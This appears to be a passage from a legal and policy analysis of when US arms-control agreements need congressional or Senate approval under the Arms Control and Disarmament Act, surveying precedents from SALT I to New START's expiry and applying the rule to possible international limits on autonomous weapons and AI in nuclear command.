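A President might try to avoid both votes by arguing that an executive agreement is itself a kind of treaty. *Weinberger v. Rossi* gives that argument some support. In 1971 Congress prohibited discrimination against American citizens in hiring at overseas military bases, except where a "treaty" allowed it. In a 1968 executive agreement, the United States had promised to prefer Filipino workers at its bases in the Philippines. Americans who lost their jobs at the Subic Bay naval base sued, arguing that an agreement the Senate had never approved could not be a treaty.

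The Supreme Court ruled against them. It noted that Congress had used the word loosely in other laws, and it did not want to assume that Congress meant to break existing promises to foreign governments without saying so clearly.

Neither reason applies to the approval requirement. The requirement's citation of Article II rules out the broad sense of "treaty", and a strict reading would not make the United States break an existing promise, because the requirement applies before the country takes on the obligation. The broad reading would also defeat the requirement, because if an agreement that the President made alone counted as a treaty, nobody would ever need the "further affirmative legislation".

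*Rossi* is more useful to a President who does ask Congress for approval. OLC read the decision to imply that Congress could cancel international obligations if it spoke clearly enough, and argued that Congress must therefore also have some power to authorize changes to them.

### What "further affirmative legislation" demands

Congress must pass a law other than the 1961 Act, and that law must authorize the obligation, not just mention it. Several cases are fairly easy to decide under this wording.

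| What Congress does | Enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a joint resolution approving a signed agreement | Yes | It becomes law when the President signs it, as the SALT I resolution did |
| Passes a law letting the President accept limits that meet stated criteria | Yes, within the criteria | Congress has authorized the obligation in advance |
| Adopts a concurrent resolution supporting an agreement | No | Both houses agree, but it never goes to the President and never becomes law |
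| Passes a law urging the President to negotiate | No | Congress has asked for talks and has not accepted their result |
| Knows about an agreement and does nothing | No | Silence is neither affirmative nor legislation |

Congress did the fourth of these in a defense authorization act for 1994, when it urged the President to discuss possible amendments to the ABM Treaty with Russia and other successor states. Nobody could reasonably have taken this as approval of whatever the negotiators agreed to.

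The statute should take effect before the agreement binds the country, even if the President has already signed the agreement. In the 1996 opinion, OLC saw no difference between authorization and "pre"-authorization, because authorizing something means permitting it before it takes legal effect.

Congress has sometimes approved a President's action after the fact. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower gave up the rights over the Amami Islands that the United States held under its peace treaty with Japan. OLC found no earlier law permitting this, but thought Congress had "impliedly ratified" it in 1960 by passing a law on economic development in the nearby Ryukyu Islands. A President could not safely rely on that method for an arms limit, because the approval requirement forbids the action unless Congress has authorized it, and approval implied by a law on another subject is hardly affirmative.

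**Earlier general laws.** A broad law passed years before the negotiations could qualify, since Congress did not require the legislation to name a particular agreement. The Supreme Court has also let Congress give Presidents wide discretion in foreign trade. But the law would have to permit the President to accept binding limits, which goes further than the 1961 Act's general authority to negotiate. The less specific the law was about which forces to cut and by how much, the more easily opponents could argue that Congress had never considered the limit at issue.

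**Appropriations.** Suppose the President promises Russia to destroy certain missiles, and Congress votes money to dismantle them. The appropriation is a law, and it affirmatively approves the spending, but Congress might have wanted to scrap old missiles without accepting a duty to keep the force small. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), a case on the wartime detention of Japanese Americans, the Supreme Court said an appropriation could approve executive action only if it plainly showed a purpose to grant the precise authority claimed. A lump sum for "arms control activities" would fail that test, but money expressly for carrying out the limits in a named agreement might pass.

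Congress could have ruled the argument out. In the War Powers Resolution of 1973, it barred anyone from inferring permission for hostilities from an appropriation that did not specifically grant it. The approval requirement has no such provision, so a President could at least try to make the argument.

**Clauses in defense authorization acts.** Defense authorization acts are ordinary legislation, and Congress could approve an arms agreement in one. It is less clear whether a clause that restricts an agreement can also authorize it. One exception to section 235's spending ban applied if the demarcation agreement matched a test in the law, which treated a defense as subject to the ABM Treaty if anyone had tested it against targets above a certain speed or range. In November 1996 the Clinton White House sent Congress a report suggesting that this exception amounted to prior authorization, and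 attached OLC's opinion of 25 November.

The Heritage Foundation, which wanted the Senate to block the agreement, accepted that Congress could authorize international agreements in advance but denied that it had done so here. The demarcation agreement also used the speed of the interceptor as a test, which was not in section 235. Three senior members of the House wrote to Clinton that adopting the report's logic would put the administration "in defiance of the law". OLC's opinion did not resolve this objection, because OLC had explained what Congress could authorize without deciding whether section 235 authorized anything.

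The critics were right about section 235, and their reasoning also applies to the approval requirement. Congress had said when it would withhold money, and lifting a ban on spending is different from giving permission to bind the country. The administration could reply that Congress had described an acceptable agreement in some detail, so it must have expected the President to make one. That might have been a fair inference, but the word "affirmative" requires more than inferring what Congress wanted.

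A President who wanted to avoid this argument could ask Congress for one sentence explicitly authorizing the United States to accept the agreement's limits. Without that sentence, even a strict domestic law, including any of the AI bills now before Congress, could restrict American companies without authorizing a promise to another country.

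## How have arms agreements been made since 1961?

Presidents have mostly acted as if the approval requirement binds them. When they accepted binding caps on American nuclear forces, they sought the Senate's consent to a treaty or, in one case, a resolution from both houses of Congress. The agreements they made without Congress's approval were usually either binding rules that left the arsenal intact, such as a rule against harassing Soviet warships, or arms cuts that neither government was legally required to make. The hardest case to square with this pattern is a binding promise in 2008 to remove all American troops from Iraq, which the President never submitted to Congress.

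This record fits the Act, but in nearly every case the President also had a political or diplomatic reason to choose the same form, which makes the record weaker evidence about the law.

### Binding caps

A treaty is the normal form for a binding cap on nuclear forces. START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each country to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers carrying at most 6,000 warheads. Ladha's *Whither the Treaty?*, a study of the legal forms of American arms control, attributes the choice of a treaty partly to START I's inspections. Each government could send officials to examine the other's nuclear forces, and Ladha thinks that terms this intrusive required a formal treaty.

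Congress has approved an arms limit of this kind by ordinary legislation only once, for the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972. The agreement froze land-based launchers and allowed the United States up to 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Congress authorized its approval in Public Law 92-448. According to FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), the authorization and Nixon's approval both came on 30 September, and the agreement took effect on 3 October. As the Act requires, Congress authorized the limits before they became binding.

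Nixon's reason for wanting a statute instead of a treaty is less clear. Ladha, following an earlier article by Benjamin Loeb, writes that the administration expected substantial resistance if it submitted the agreement as a treaty. But in August 1972 the Senate consented to the companion ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. The Interim Agreement was more controversial because it let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, and Congress added a request from Senator Henry Jackson that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits. The agreement's five-year term may also have mattered, since State Department rules list proposed duration among the factors for choosing an agreement's form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Related Issues Concerning International Security Agreements*.

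Nixon's lawyers were aware of the Act, because OLC had analyzed it that June in its advice on the Standstill Agreement. SALT I is therefore one of the few cases with direct evidence that the executive branch considered the approval requirement while making an arms agreement.

Before the 2002 Moscow Treaty, George W. Bush planned to reduce American nuclear forces without asking Russia to sign anything. Officials argued that the United States did not need a treaty to cut its own arsenal, and the administration accepted one only after Russia insisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). The treaty bound each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012.

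Bush's first plan needed no approval under the Act because it would not have obligated the United States to do anything. Once Russia got a binding promise, the Act required a treaty or a statute, and the Senate consented to the treaty by 95 votes to 0 in March 2003. Two other facts explain the use of a treaty about as well as the Act does. Joe Biden and Jesse Helms, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, had written to Secretary of State Colin Powell in March 2002 that the agreement should come to the Senate as a treaty. Russia also had a legal reason to prefer one, since a 1995 Russian statute required both houses of parliament to approve disarmament treaties, as Bunn and Rhinelander explain, so a binding agreement would have been a formal treaty in Moscow anyway.

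### Binding agreements that Presidents made alone

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. They agreed on improvements to this "hot line" in 1971 and 1984. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules to stop the two navies' ships and aircraft from harassing each other. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range ballistic missile.

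All three were binding executive agreements that no legislature approved. They are easy cases under the Act because none eliminated or capped any weapons.

The three agreements are slightly more informative because they predate the 1994 exemption for minor limits. Before then, a government lawyer who thought the Incidents at Sea Agreement limited the armed forces even a little would have had trouble defending it under the Act. The agreements therefore suggest that the executive branch did not regard binding rules of conduct as limits at all. It is also possible that nobody raised the question, since few members of Congress would have objected to helping the two navies avoid collisions.

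Two executive agreements on nuclear material came closer to limiting weapons. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy up to 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium taken from Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 new ones. It promised not to use the uranium in its own weapons and let Russian observers visit the plants that processed it. In June 1994 the United States promised not to resume making weapons plutonium in its closed reactors, and Russia promised in return to convert two similar reactors of its own to civilian use.

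Congress added the words "in a militarily significant manner" to the Act less than eight weeks before the plutonium agreement, so the agreement's defenders could use the new exemption. The uranium agreement came before the exemption existed, so its defenders would have had to say that a promise not to put certain material into weapons does not limit armaments. Bunn and Rhinelander later took that view of the plutonium agreement.

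Neither agreement is a strong precedent for limiting an ingredient that the military needs. The United States already had far more highly enriched uranium than its weapons needed, and it had stopped producing plutonium for weapons in 1988. Both promises were useful mainly because of what Russia gave up in return.

The agreement with Iraq is much harder to reconcile with the Act. On 17 November 2008 the Bush administration signed a binding security agreement that required all American troops, then about 150,000, to leave Iraq by 31 December 2011. Several Iraqi institutions had to approve it. The administration did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty or ask Congress for a statute.

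If "limit the Armed Forces" includes limits on where troops may be, the agreement with Iraq set a binding and militarily significant limit that the President accepted without Congress. But the controversy that the Congressional Research Service describes was mostly about military commitments rather than limits. Critics argued that the agreement provided for American combat operations and might involve defending the Iraqi government, and Presidents had usually submitted promises of that kind as treaties. The defense was that Congress had arguably given implied permission for short-term agreements that helped the troops do their work, because it had authorized the war in 2002 and kept funding it.

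Implied permission would not satisfy the Act, which requires "affirmative legislation", and a law that authorizes a war does not obviously authorize a promise to end it by a certain date. But the President had other defenses. The army would be just as large after it left Iraq and could be sent anywhere else. The United States also had little right to stay, because the United Nations mandate for its forces was due to expire at the end of 2008 and they would then need Iraq's consent. Promising to leave by an agreed date therefore gave up less than promising to disband the units would have.

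The Iraq case also follows a long-standing practice, since agreements about American bases and troops abroad have almost always taken a form other than a treaty. It is therefore a useful precedent for a President who wants to make a binding promise about where forces will be stationed, but it is almost no help as a precedent for limiting the size of those forces or their weapons.

### Promises without legal force

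In 1986 the United States, Canada and 33 European countries adopted the Stockholm accord on military exercises. They promised to give advance notice of large maneuvers, invite foreign observers and allow inspections on the ground. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the accord also limited the size of maneuvers by American and other forces. The Senate never voted on it. Ronald Reagan insisted that the accord be a "political obligation", but he also wanted enough verification to "assure that what has been promised will be done".

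The Stockholm Document shows that a nonbinding agreement can be detailed and verifiable, and that its participants can take it seriously. Had it been binding, a lawyer could have argued that capping the size of an army's exercises limited the army and therefore required a treaty or statute. The nonbinding form avoided that problem, though Reagan may have chosen it for other reasons. The same group of countries had already used a nonbinding text for the Helsinki Accords of 1975.

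The detargeting pledge of 14 January 1994 required much less of the United States. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer be routinely aimed at any country. Technicians only had to change the control systems' settings, and could change them back. The White House could say only that Russia had described its own measures as comparable. Even a binding version might not have counted as a limit, since every missile stayed in place and ready to use.

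In 2022 the United States pledged not to test ground-launched missiles by destroying satellites, which scatters debris in orbit. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Kimball and Giacomo (2024) in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* that 37 countries had made similar statements or passed similar laws by April 2024. Stewart denied that the United States opposed binding agreements. The idea was to settle first what conduct was harmful and how to detect it, and to write a treaty later if governments could agree on definitions.

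That is a diplomatic reason for starting with a nonbinding promise, and it would apply even without the Act. In the same interview, Stewart said the administration could not ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty "just as a sole executive decision". But that treaty was already before the Senate, so the remark does not show how officials would have treated a new agreement.

### Parallel steps

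In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union took several steps to limit their weapons and forces without a signed agreement or a vote. In 1963 American and Soviet officials each announced that their country did not intend to put nuclear weapons into orbit. Bunn and Rhinelander list several similar exchanges under Kennedy and Johnson, including announcements of cuts in military budgets and in the production of nuclear material for weapons. The two governments also secretly withdrew some troops from East and West Germany.

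Four years later the two countries accepted a binding ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, as part of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and Johnson asked the Senate for its consent. The Senate voted on this legal duty, whereas the President had acted alone when the same restriction on the same weapons was a statement of intention. Still, the treaty also dealt with territorial claims in space and many other subjects, so Johnson would probably have used the treaty form even without the Act.

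The largest arms cuts made in this way came in 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and Bush wanted its scattered nuclear weapons under central control. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons from Europe and all of them from surface ships. It would also dismantle more than 3,000 warheads, take its long-range bombers off alert, and end several missile programs. Gorbachev replied by withdrawing nuclear weapons from Soviet ships and outlying bases and taking about 500 intercontinental missiles off alert.

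If Bush had made these cuts in a binding agreement, they would clearly have needed approval. Parallel announcements avoided that requirement, but a treaty would have been impractical anyway, because START I had taken about nine years to negotiate and the Soviet Union had only three months left. Congress supported the effort, and later in 1991 it passed the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Congress did not object to the cuts, probably because its members liked the policy, so its silence doesn't necessarily mean that they had considered the legal question.

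The lack of obligation left Russia free to move more slowly. In February 1997 a senior Pentagon official, Walter Slocombe, reported that Russia had made "far less progress" than the United States and probably had about ten times as many shorter-range weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, made a similar complaint in February 2026, calling Russia's advantage in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States.

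A President's opponents may object in advance to arms cuts made without a treaty. In June 2013 Barack Obama said in Berlin that the United States could safely reduce its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third. He hoped to negotiate the cuts with Russia, but Republicans worried that his administration would make them without a treaty. Bob Corker, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, said that Secretary of State John Kerry had given an assurance that any further cuts would come through a treaty.

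Kerry's reported assurance went further than the Act, which would have allowed approval by statute and would not have stopped Obama from simply retiring warheads. The assurance is better understood as a political promise to a senator whose help the administration needed. Russia showed little interest in the proposal, and relations collapsed after it seized Crimea in 2014, so the proposal never led to an arms limit that could test the Act's requirement.

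### Observing limits that had no legal force

Washington and Moscow had an earlier gap in their agreed limits on offensive weapons, after the early 1970s and before New START expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast (Lewis and Stein, 2026), attributes this point to Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States. The gap arose because SALT I expired and the United States never ratified SALT II, but both countries largely kept to the limits anyway.

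The SALT I Interim Agreement was due to expire on 3 October 1977, before its replacement was ready. The Carter administration did not sign an extension. In September it declared that the United States intended to do nothing inconsistent with the agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed similar restraint, and the Soviet government made a parallel statement.

Congress had authorized a five-year agreement, so a binding extension would have needed a new vote of approval. The Carter administration instead chose a form that created no obligation. This is some of the best circumstantial evidence that the approval requirement has influenced Presidents. But a vote would also have started a debate about SALT during the SALT II negotiations, and Carter had good reason to avoid that debate.

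Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it. Ladha writes that both countries still followed its provisions "by and large".

The legal basis for observing the unratified SALT II treaty changed. While Carter still hoped to ratify it, the customary duty not to defeat a signed treaty's purpose gave some support for restraint. Reagan opposed ratification, which made that justification much weaker. In 1982 his administration announced that it would not undercut existing agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Under this policy, Reagan decided in 1985 to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one could enter service without exceeding the limits.

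If "obligate" covered every promise a government keeps in practice, Reagan's policy would have been hard to defend under the Act, since the United States gave up a submarine under it without a treaty or a statute. On the narrower reading, Reagan was following a policy he could drop, and he did so in November 1986, when the United States put into service one more bomber with cruise missiles than SALT II allowed. Earlier that year the House had voted to deny money for weapons above the limits, but the provision did not become law. House members evidently knew that the President's policy gave them no legal assurance.

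The Act gave critics in Congress an obvious objection to both policies, and at least one of them very likely raised it. Neither policy led to a court decision on what "obligate" means.

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to its central limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

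Accounts of what happened next conflict. Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had agreed to observe the terms for at least six months while they discussed a new deal, but that the arrangement would not be legally formalized. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov responded that any extension could only be formal, according to TribLive's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov then told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. On 17 February, according to RFE/RL's *New START*, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, denied knowing of any such agreement and said that the United States was "no longer bound".

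The approval requirement does not depend on which of them was right, because neither version legally obligated the United States. The American official who described a handshake deal said that it had no legal form, and if there was no deal, each country was following its own policy. Yeaw's denial would have been useful to a lawyer worried about the Act, but the administration had a simpler reason for it. It wanted a new agreement that included China and all Russian nuclear weapons, and admitting that the old limits still applied would have weakened its case.

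It is also unclear how long the restraint has lasted. DiNanno said in February that the United States had spare nuclear capacity it could use if the President decided to. In July Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Washington had not officially announced an increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use this capacity and to refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026)). In November a Russian-led military alliance regretted that Putin's proposal to preserve the status quo had not been carried out (Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)). This suggests that Moscow no longer thought it had a deal, and it may never have thought so.

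Without inspections or agreed definitions, neither government can be sure what the other is doing. Lewis and Stein gave the example of American submarines, which could return to port and leave with more warheads on their missiles. Under the treaty, the Navy had also disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine, apparently in a way it could reverse.

The years just before New START expired are a poor test of the rule. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's caps, and Stewart said in 2024 that the United States expected to respond in kind. Those caps were part of a treaty that the Senate had approved and that was still in force.

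The next agreement could be a better test. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement contained no steps toward limits. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply with it, which is good evidence that the text is nonbinding. Trump told Fox News the same day that China had responded to requests for restraint by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons. A binding promise to give them up would need approval under any reasonable reading of the Act.

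### What practice can show about the law

The table lists the main cases. "Later commentary" means that Bunn and Rhinelander discussed the Act's effect on the case in 1997.

| Case | What the United States accepted | Form | Who approved it besides the President | Did anyone invoke the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Five-year caps on missile launchers | Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress | Yes, OLC discussed it in 1972 |
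| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Cap of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | Article II treaty | The Senate | Unclear |
| Hot line (1963), Incidents at Sea (1972), launch notification (1988) | Rules on communication and conduct | Sole executive agreements | Nobody | Later commentary |
| Plutonium agreement, 1994 | No more weapons plutonium from closed reactors | Executive agreement | Nobody | Later commentary |
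| Iraq security agreement, 2008 | All troops out by the end of 2011 | Executive agreement | Nobody in the United States | Unclear; the main dispute was about combat operations |
| Stockholm accord, 1986 | Notice, inspection and limits for military exercises | Nonbinding commitment | Nobody | Later commentary |
| Detargeting, 1994 | Missiles not aimed at any country day to day | Nonbinding commitment | Nobody | Later commentary |
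| Weapons in orbit, 1963 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Reciprocal unilateral measures | Nobody | Later commentary |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Withdrawals, and over 3,000 warheads dismantled | Reciprocal unilateral measures | Nobody | Later commentary |
| SALT I after 1977 | Continued observance of expired caps | Reciprocal unilateral measures | Nobody | Unclear |
| SALT II, until 1986 | Observance of unratified caps | Signed treaty, then policy | Nobody | Unclear |
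| Proposed cuts, 2013 | Nothing in the end | None | Nobody | Unclear |
| New START after February 2026 | Possibly informal observance of the caps | Disputed; nonbinding if it existed | Nobody | No sign of it so far |

None of these cases is a clear example of a President agreeing to a binding, militarily significant cap on American weapons without ever seeking approval. The nearest are the Iraq agreement, which concerned where troops were, and the Standstill Agreement, which Nixon made while he was asking Congress for approval. Courts sometimes use past practice to decide how far a President's power extends. In the 1952 steel seizure case, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a long, unbroken practice could count as evidence of presidential power if Congress had known about it and never questioned it. A President who wanted to bind the country to a missile cap without Congress would have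 no such practice to cite.

The absence of examples doesn't prove that the Act stopped anyone. Ladha mainly argues that domestic politics determines the legal form of an arms agreement, and each form has practical advantages that a President would consider even without the Act. A treaty is harder for the next President to abandon quietly, so foreign governments may demand one, as Russia did in 2002. Senators can also punish a President who bypasses them, as the disputes over the ABM and CFE treaties showed. Any of these reasons could produce the same pattern of treaties without the approval requirement.

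Practice is better evidence on nonbinding promises. Presidents of both parties have used them for arms limits since 1963, often in public. Congress has rewritten the Act once in that time, in 1994, when the cuts of 1991 were recent and well known. It kept the word "obligate" and narrowed the rule by exempting minor limits. If members had thought that Bush's announcements evaded the Act, they could easily have amended it then to cover such promises. Their inaction makes the narrow reading of "obligate" more convincing, but it isn't conclusive, since legislators often leave a text alone because they haven't thought about it.

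The same reasoning works less well for the binding agreements that Presidents made alone. Congress knew about the hot line and the Incidents at Sea Agreement and didn't object, but it could have thought that they were not limits, that they were too minor to fight over, or that they were good ideas. In a future agreement, a President could bind the country to very strict rules of conduct if such rules are never limits, but would still need approval for strict rules if Congress merely tolerated some harmless ones.

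The most useful evidence would be legal advice written before an agreement, when a President wanted to bind the country alone and had to ask whether the Act allowed it. The best-known opinion of this kind, OLC's from 1972, was written after the standstill had begun. If government lawyers have at other times persuaded a President to drop a binding promise or make it nonbinding, the public record would show only the resulting agreement, which would look like a political choice.

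## Would limits on military AI need approval under the Act?

A binding ban or cap on a class of autonomous weapons would almost certainly need a treaty or a statute, but a binding agreement to exchange information would not, nor would most agreements on testing. Rules about how armed forces use AI are harder to classify. The President could probably promise China, without asking Congress, that no AI system may authorize a nuclear launch, but somewhat stronger versions of that promise would need approval.

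### What governments have promised so far

The United States does not appear to have made any binding international commitment specifically about military AI. In the best-known text, from November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need" for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That wording affirms a need without accepting a duty. China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have each made similar statements of their own. But as of July 2026, according to the factsheet, governments had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations.

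In February 2023 the Biden administration issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Fox News described it as nonbinding guidance, under which countries should keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear weapons. Representative Stephen Lynch proposed a law requiring the Pentagon to follow it. The law would have created a duty under American law, but no obligation to other countries.

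On 6 November 2025 the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved two resolutions on military AI. The broader one passed by 166 votes to 5. The other, on AI in nuclear command systems, passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States voted against both, although it had supported a similar version of the broader resolution a year earlier. Its delegation objected that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

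A yes vote would not have needed approval under the Act, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations. The votes help show which agreements the Trump administration might accept. It opposed a resolution urging human control over nuclear weapons, but in May 2026 it restated human control as American policy, and in November it discussed human control of military operations directly with China. Its objection seems to be mainly to the global forum.

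### American policy and law

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but must now tell Congress within 30 days.

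This standard requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a person controlling each shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. The directive creates no obligation to other countries, and the administration can loosen or tighten it without a vote in Congress.

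Congress has made only a mild statement on AI and nuclear launch. In section 1638 of the defense act of December 2024, reproduced by CustomsMobile, Congress declared it national policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a President's decision on nuclear weapons. The section's official heading describes it as a "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an archive of AI laws. The House had earlier approved a stricter measure, a ban on using federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lacked meaningful human control. *Why humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group that supported the ban, describes how the policy statement replaced it in the compromise bill.

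Some members of Congress are again trying to ban the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to do so in March 2026, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a flat ban into its draft of the 2027 defense act, covering any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

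By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense act, but the Senate's version had not moved past committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The ban does not appear to have become law. American statutes currently state a policy of human control over nuclear launch but do not expressly prohibit an AI launch decision.

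### Four kinds of commitment

The table applies the four questions for a draft clause to the main kinds of agreement on military AI. Each agreement is assumed to be legally binding, because the rule would not cover a nonbinding one.

| Commitment | Does it limit forces or armaments? | Is it militarily significant? | Closest earlier agreement | Is approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or cap on a class of autonomous weapons | Yes | Very likely, unless the weapons have little value | SALT I caps on launchers | Yes, with high confidence |
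| Rule on use | Usually not, but a strict rule can work as a ban | Depends on the capability it takes away | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Usually not, with moderate confidence |
| Testing and review standards | Not unless useful weapons cannot pass | Rarely | No close match | Usually not, with fairly high confidence |
| Notification and information exchange | No | No | 1988 agreement on missile launch notices | No, with very high confidence |

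### Bans and caps on autonomous weapons

Suppose a draft agreement with China reads: "Neither Party shall deploy more than 1,000 armed drones able to select and attack targets without an operator." The clause creates a legal duty and sets a cap, and military-owned armed drones are armaments on any reading of the term. The clause is equivalent to the SALT I cap on missile launchers, for which Nixon obtained a statute.

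The Pentagon's plans suggest that such a cap would be militarily significant. It wants to combine its scattered drone programs in a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the command's mission of using cheap unmanned systems to "deliver persistent combat power". But "unmanned" also covers remotely piloted drones, so the plans are better evidence about a cap on all military drones than about one on autonomous drones alone.

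The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is more direct evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Officials who fight this hard to keep an option open probably think it has military value. They may also have been defending a broader principle. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

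The effect of a ban on offensive, fully autonomous weapons should be judged against the forces the United States would otherwise have while the ban lasted. A President's lawyer could argue that the ban would give up nothing today. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), a natural reading of the Pentagon's directive is that the military does not currently authorize any such weapon. But the same article mentions American projects that could eventually produce them, including one for armed jet skis.

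A ban on weapons of little military value might not need approval under the Act. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre's study of past attempts at arms control, concludes that it succeeds most often when the weapon isn't especially valuable. It also suggests that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces come to rely on it, as governments did with lasers designed to blind people. The AI weapons that governments are most likely to ban are therefore also the ones most likely to fall under the Act's exemption for minor limits. For example, if American commanders had no use for an autonomous weapon that its operators could not switch off, a President acting alone could plausibly agree never to field one.

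### What if nobody can count the weapons?

Satellites that can count missile silos can't detect software. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one, and that a government could change the software as soon as inspectors left. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that AI's most important effects may appear in the systems it changes, and that these effects are hard to capture in treaties that count or ban objects.

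A rule about weapons software can limit armaments even if the number of weapons stays the same, because Congress wrote "limit", and a limit need not be a number. If the United States promised to remove the guidance systems from its missiles, it would have as many missiles as before, but they would be far less useful. The promise would also bind the United States whether or not China could verify compliance.

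A promise that would require only a change in procedure is harder to classify. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It could apparently carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to attack. The United States could comply with a ban on autonomous weapons by continuing to use the drone in this way. Applied to the Altius, such a ban looks like a rule of conduct, similar to the 1994 detargeting pledge.

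But a drone's usefulness can depend largely on its autonomy. An operator needs a radio link to approve an attack, and an enemy can jam that link. Russia has deployed a drone, the V2U, that can reportedly choose and attack targets where radio control is impossible. If the United States had promised never to let its drones do the same, it might be unable to use them in some of the places where it needed them most.

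A binding promise of that kind would therefore probably be a militarily significant limit, even if nobody dismantled any drones. That conclusion is less certain than it would be for a cap on missile launchers, because it depends on forecasts about jamming and tactics, and much of the evidence would be secret.

Because limits on military AI are hard to verify, negotiators may also turn to agreements that more clearly need approval. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting features that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size or payload. Governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including remotely piloted ones. Several Cold War treaties likewise restricted whole classes of missile, although the real concern was the nuclear weapons they might carry.

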